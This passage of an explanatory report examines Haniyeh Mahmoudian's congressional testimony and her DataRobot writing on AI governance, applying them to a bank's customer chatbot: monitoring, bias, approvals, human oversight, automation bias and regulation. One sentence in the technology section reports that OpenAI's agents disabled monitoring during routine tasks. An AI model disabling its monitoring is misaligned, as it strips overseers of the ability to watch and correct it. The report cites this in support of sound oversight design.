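The bank can't detect errors in the answers by measuring drift in the questions. If the bank raises a fee and nobody updates the document store, customers will ask the same questions as before and get wrong answers. The vendor might also change the model. The bank can catch both problems by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions with known answers every night.

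### Do the methods already exist?

Mahmoudian told Congress that developers were neglecting methods that "already exist today", by which she meant methods for explanation, monitoring, bias mitigation and privacy. Some of these carry over from predictive models to LLMs much better than others.

Monitoring carries over best from the credit model to the assistant. The bank can record response times and costs just as easily, and its monitoring for drift needs only some adaptation. But repayments and defaults show the bank where its credit model was wrong. It has no comparable record of the assistant's false statements, so it has to pay experts to find them.

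Access controls, private hosting and the removal of account numbers protect privacy much as before, but they work less well on free text, such as the call center note about the nurse.

Bias mitigation transfers poorly to chat assistants. DataRobot's documentation describes a step before or after modeling that reduces bias "across classes in a protected feature", meaning a data column such as sex or age, but a chat message has no such column. Testing the assistant on its customers' dialects, as Orji advised, can find bias but does not remove it.

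Explanation is the weakest of the four. Software can estimate how much each input contributed to a credit model's result, for example that high debts added three points to an applicant's risk. An assistant can cite the passage it retrieved, which lets an employee check the answer, but the citation doesn't establish why the model wrote "fourteen days". If the bank asks the assistant for its reasons, the reply is more generated text, which may also be wrong.

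Her complaint that developers neglected these methods also fits generative AI less well. Michael Schmidt, her co-author at DataRobot, told SiliconANGLE (2024) that many companies were unsure whether they could test their models thoroughly enough. In a survey that DataRobot (2024) cited when it launched new monitoring tools, 45 percent of AI professionals reported difficulty making their models reliable and consistent. DataRobot has reason to stress this difficulty because it sells tools to address it, but many organizations plausibly wanted to test and did not know how. Mahmoudian herself called for research on guardrails at the hearing, which suggests that she did not think the existing methods were enough.

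### The conflict of interest

On 9 November 2023 DataRobot (2023) announced guard models, correctness checks and cost monitoring for generative AI. Mahmoudian's article recommending these features appeared at about the same time and called DataRobot, her employer, "a beacon" and an industry leader. The only figures she gave for the platform were for volume of use, with more than a million AI projects and a trillion predictions. She did not say how many leaks the guards caught, how often they raised false alarms, or how well the correctness score matched expert judgment. DataRobot's documentation now lists the guardrails as a "premium feature".

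Mahmoudian's testimony is the best evidence that her list of checks is her honest professional view. Speaking for herself four months before the launch, she asked for systems that people can monitor, understand and correct, and for updates based on user feedback. She did not name any product. She also asked for faster government purchasing of AI tools, which would benefit companies like her employer, but she called for proper evaluation as well. Her testimony does not show that DataRobot's versions of these checks work.

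She also suggested how a buyer might get that evidence, telling the House Armed Services Committee that businesses ask for a proof of value before they buy and that a standard procedure would make this faster. The bank could have its staff label 5,000 past answers and run every vendor's guard on them, including DataRobot's. At a rate of 1 percent, only about 50 of those answers would contain sensitive data, too few to measure the catch rate precisely, so the staff should add several hundred known cases. They should count false alarms only on the original 5,000, because that mix matches the assistant's ordinary output.

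## Assigning responsibility, approval and human oversight

Suppose the bank's tests show that 3 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong. Someone has to decide whether that is good enough to launch, and someone has to take responsibility for the mistakes afterward. In her written testimony to Congress, Mahmoudian said that trust in AI requires attention to people, processes and technology. She was discussing the armed forces, but these three categories also suit a company.

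### People

Mahmoudian wanted everyone who builds, deploys or uses an AI system to understand AI well enough for their own job. At the hearing, Representative Pat Fallon asked her how to educate members of Congress, some of whom barely understood social media. According to the House Armed Services Committee's record, she replied that senior leaders without a technical background should learn what AI is, what it can do and what its limits are. Data scientists need more technical training. She wanted the training to continue as AI changes.

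She also wanted the training to cover ethics. The Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, but she told Representative Ro Khanna that they were still abstract. Staff needed to learn how the principles applied to the systems they worked on.

At the bank, the directors need to know that the assistant can invent a payment holiday, because they decide whether to accept that risk. The engineers need to know how to measure how often this happens. The call center employees who check the assistant's drafts need practice on realistic mistakes, such as a polite, fluent reply that uses last year's loan terms.

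### Process

Mahmoudian told Congress that AI governance consists of the rules, policies and procedures that cover a system from data collection through development, testing and deployment to monitoring in use. She said it should establish "clear lines of responsibility" for AI systems and their outcomes.

Responsibility for outcomes is harder to assign. When the assistant offers a customer a payment holiday that doesn't exist, the vendor can blame the bank's documents, the lending department can blame the search software, and the engineers can blame the vendor's model. The bank can settle this in advance by making one executive answerable for everything the assistant tells customers. The lending department can still be responsible for keeping the loan terms current, but its lapses would not excuse the executive.

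Mahmoudian pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published that January. She noted that NAIAC's first report recommended that the White House encourage federal agencies to use the framework or something similar. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as voluntary, with three phases for mapping, measuring and managing risks. A fourth function, "govern", covers the policies and responsibilities behind these three. NIST also published a playbook of suggested actions.

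The bank maps a risk when it notes that the assistant could mislead people who have missed a payment. It measures the risk when lending staff check a sample of these answers and find 4 percent wrong. It manages the risk when it sends those questions to employees until the error rate falls below 1 percent. Governing means establishing who set the 1 percent limit and who may change it. NIST's framework sets no limit, so two banks could both follow it and tolerate very different error rates.

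In her article for DataRobot, Mahmoudian described several controls that put these responsibilities into practice. An approval workflow keeps an LLM system from going into real use until the right people have approved it. The software also logs key events in deployment and notifies staff of important changes. Access controls limit who can use the LLM.

Suppose an engineer replaces the loan terms in the assistant's document store. The compliance officer approves the change, and the software records both names, the time and the document version. The call center gets a notice. The log shows who changed the assistant but not what the assistant told a particular customer, so the bank needs a separate record of the conversations.

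### Technology

Mahmoudian told Congress that people should be able to track how an AI system reaches its decisions, and to intervene or correct it when necessary. The bank can do these things only if it prepares before anything goes wrong.

A customer complains that the assistant gave her fourteen days to apply for a payment holiday when the limit was ten. Staff look up the conversation and find that the search software retrieved a withdrawn version of the terms. They stop the assistant from answering questions about payment holidays and send those questions to employees. They then delete the old document, find the other customers who received the same answer and write to them all.

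If the bank had stored only the replies, staff would know that the answer was wrong but not which document had caused it. If staff could only switch the assistant off entirely, a manager might hesitate to do so over one complaint on a busy day. The records and alerts also have to be inaccessible to the assistant, since OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring while carrying out routine tasks.

### Oversight that grows with the stakes

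Representative Matt Gaetz asked Mahmoudian how ethicists thought about soft power, and what it would mean for the United States, rather than China, to lead in sending 100,000 AI robot doctors to Africa, Latin America or elsewhere in the Global South. She answered that a country should embed its values in its AI systems, and that the degree of human oversight should depend on the risk. An AI system can recommend a film on its own because a bad recommendation does little harm, but it should not make a lethal decision. In such cases it should give people information, point out patterns they may have missed, and leave the judgment to them.

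Her two examples are easy to classify, but Gaetz's robot doctor falls between them. It could probably explain how to store a medicine without human approval, but changing a heart patient's dose without approval is harder to justify. She did not say where to draw the line. Most of a bank's decisions also fall between her two examples.

The arrangement below illustrates how a bank might apply Mahmoudian's rule to a customer assistant. It is not her advice, because she never applied the rule to one.

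| Use | Who approves it | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply | The head of customer service approves the use once, and an employee approves each draft | The question, the documents retrieved, the draft, and the employee's name and changes |
| Sending a reply that nobody has read | The compliance department approves each topic, such as opening hours, and keeps questions about hardship with employees | The question, the documents retrieved, the reply, the guard models' scores, and the versions of the model and documents |
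| Granting a refund | The head of finance sets a limit, such as $30, up to which the assistant may refund a fee, and an employee approves anything larger | The fee, the amount, the rule that justified the refund, and the approver's name |

The bank should judge each use of the assistant by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it in time. Sending a message can do more harm than issuing a refund. If the assistant wrongly refunds a $30 fee, the bank loses $30, but a customer who is wrongly told that she can skip a payment may miss it and damage her credit record.

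### Whether oversight limits scale

Gaetz objected that her approach would "substantially impact scalability". Mahmoudian replied that comprehensive governance need not be an obstacle. Once an organization has standards and policies, she said, it can apply them to each new use of AI.

They were talking about time spent on different tasks. Suppose the bank takes twelve weeks to design an approval process and put its first AI system through it, and three weeks for each later system. Five systems then take 24 weeks, whereas starting afresh each time would take 60. This is the saving Mahmoudian had in mind. But a reusable approval process doesn't shorten the time an employee needs to read a reply. At two minutes each, reading all of the assistant's 100,000 daily answers would take more than 400 full-time employees.

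Her own rule is a better answer to Gaetz than the one she gave him. If the bank decides that 95 percent of the answers are safe to send unread, about 21 employees can check the rest. An opinion article in ENR, a construction industry magazine, similarly argues that checking every AI calculation in engineering by hand would undermine the point of using AI, and that regulators should instead define the critical components that need human verification.

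Evidence from the federal government gives each of them some support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that officials at 10 of 12 agencies thought existing federal policies, such as those on data privacy, might hinder their adoption of generative AI. Yet agencies' reported uses of generative AI rose about ninefold under such policies, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

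The GAO's figures show that rules did not prevent rapid growth, but not that governance caused it, because the technology was also new and improving quickly and there was no group of agencies without rules for comparison. Mahmoudian's claim that governance is compatible with scale is therefore better supported than her claim that it makes scale possible.

### How well people catch AI errors

Human oversight protects customers only if the reviewers notice mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into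 three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for the doctors with unaltered recommendations.

Some of that gap may come from losing useful help rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group received good recommendations, not none. The trial was small and included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show how much the training helped. But it does show that trained professionals can still do markedly worse when an LLM gives them wrong answers. This weakens any plan that relies on role-based training to make human review safe.

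The bank's reviewers may find the task harder because errors are rare. An employee who checks 240 drafts a day, of which 1 percent are wrong, will see only two or three bad ones and may start approving drafts out of habit. The bank can measure this by secretly adding 100 drafts with known errors over a month, while making sure none reach a customer. If employees catch 70 of them, the bank should assume that about three in ten real errors also get through. It can then reduce the number of drafts per person, or require reviewers to open the source document before approving a reply about money.

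### Buying AI faster

Mahmoudian also wanted the government to buy AI more quickly. She told Congress that data changes over time, so after a long procurement process a tool may be obsolete and need retraining before anyone uses it. Representative William Keating asked whether Congress could change the purchasing rules for AI alone. She stressed that "military is not my area of expertise" but, drawing on business practice, suggested that standardized evaluations would shorten the process.

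C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) reported that the GAO had found the previous month that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. The auditors were concerned that the armed services might buy AI without consistently addressing its particular challenges. The standard evaluation she suggested would help with that whether or not it saved time.

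The other witnesses disagreed with Mahmoudian more in emphasis than in substance. Alexandr Wang said that fast purchasing channels already existed and should be expanded, and he wanted testing to be a standard part of procurement. Klon Kitchen put more weight on speed, saying that guardrails mattered but that the government should not have to clear them before it could begin. Mahmoudian's approval step is such a requirement, although a low-risk system could pass it quickly.

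In April 2025 the White House budget office took a similar approach for civilian agencies. It told them to remove barriers to AI and buy it more efficiently, while requiring testing, staff training and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. But the policy excluded national security systems, which include many of the military uses she was testifying about.

Standardized evaluation saves a buyer time only if the test fits the use. The bank could ask every vendor's LLM the same 200 questions about the bank's loan terms and compare the results within days. Those questions would be little help in evaluating a fraud detection tool. The bank would also need to repeat the test whenever a vendor updated its model, so its contracts should require notice of updates.

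### Regulation and the law in December 2026

Mahmoudian supported regulation that varies with the risk, as her rule on oversight does. In an interview with ZDNet (2021), she welcomed the defined list of high-risk uses in the European Union's draft AI law. Her later interview with Regulating AI covered the EU law's risk framework and the need for flexible legislation. A defined list conflicts with flexibility. It lets companies know which uses are high-risk, but legislators cannot list uses that nobody has thought of yet, and the EU wrote its draft more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. At the hearing, Representative Andy Kim asked whether countries should consider an international treaty. She said the United States needed both governance at home and cooperation with its allies, but did not propose a form for that cooperation.

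She was more definite about privacy, calling basic privacy protection "something that the federal government should take care of" in comments to EE Times that Qwoted reproduces. She probably said this in January 2023, when DataRobot's newsroom page listed an article on European and American moves to address AI ethics. Hayadan's *The European Union and the United States are promoting moves to address*, apparently a retelling of the same article, contrasts Europe's single planned law with the American mix of federal guidance and state and city laws.

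The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a bill made significant progress in 2022 and then stalled. It counted 12 states with comprehensive laws of their own when it wrote, and about 20 have one now. Corporate Compliance Insights describes decades of failure to pass a federal law, with disputes over whether it should override state laws. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 does require banks to protect customers' financial information and explain how they share it. A customer who tells a shop's chatbot about her cancer treatment may have much less protection, depending on her state.

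White & Case describes American AI regulation as also developing mainly in the states. According to Legal 500, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from its 2025 budget law, and President Trump issued an order that December asserting federal authority to challenge state laws. In Fortune (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for a federal framework, complained that AI developers still lacked clear legal obligations.

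The EU's AI Act goes further by placing duties on organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it. An organization that uses AI for a high-risk purpose, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties closely match what Mahmoudian recommended. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and national governments backed a new date of December 2027 for uses of this kind, so banks that lend in Europe probably have until then to prepare.

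Some duties came earlier. In February 2025 the Act began to require organizations to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, though the Commission later proposed that governments encourage this instead. Since August 2026, developers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Mahmoudian had discussed the need for such disclosure in her interview with Regulating AI. An assistant that only explains fees is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the stricter duties could apply if the bank lets it assess customers' creditworthiness to decide who gets a payment holiday.
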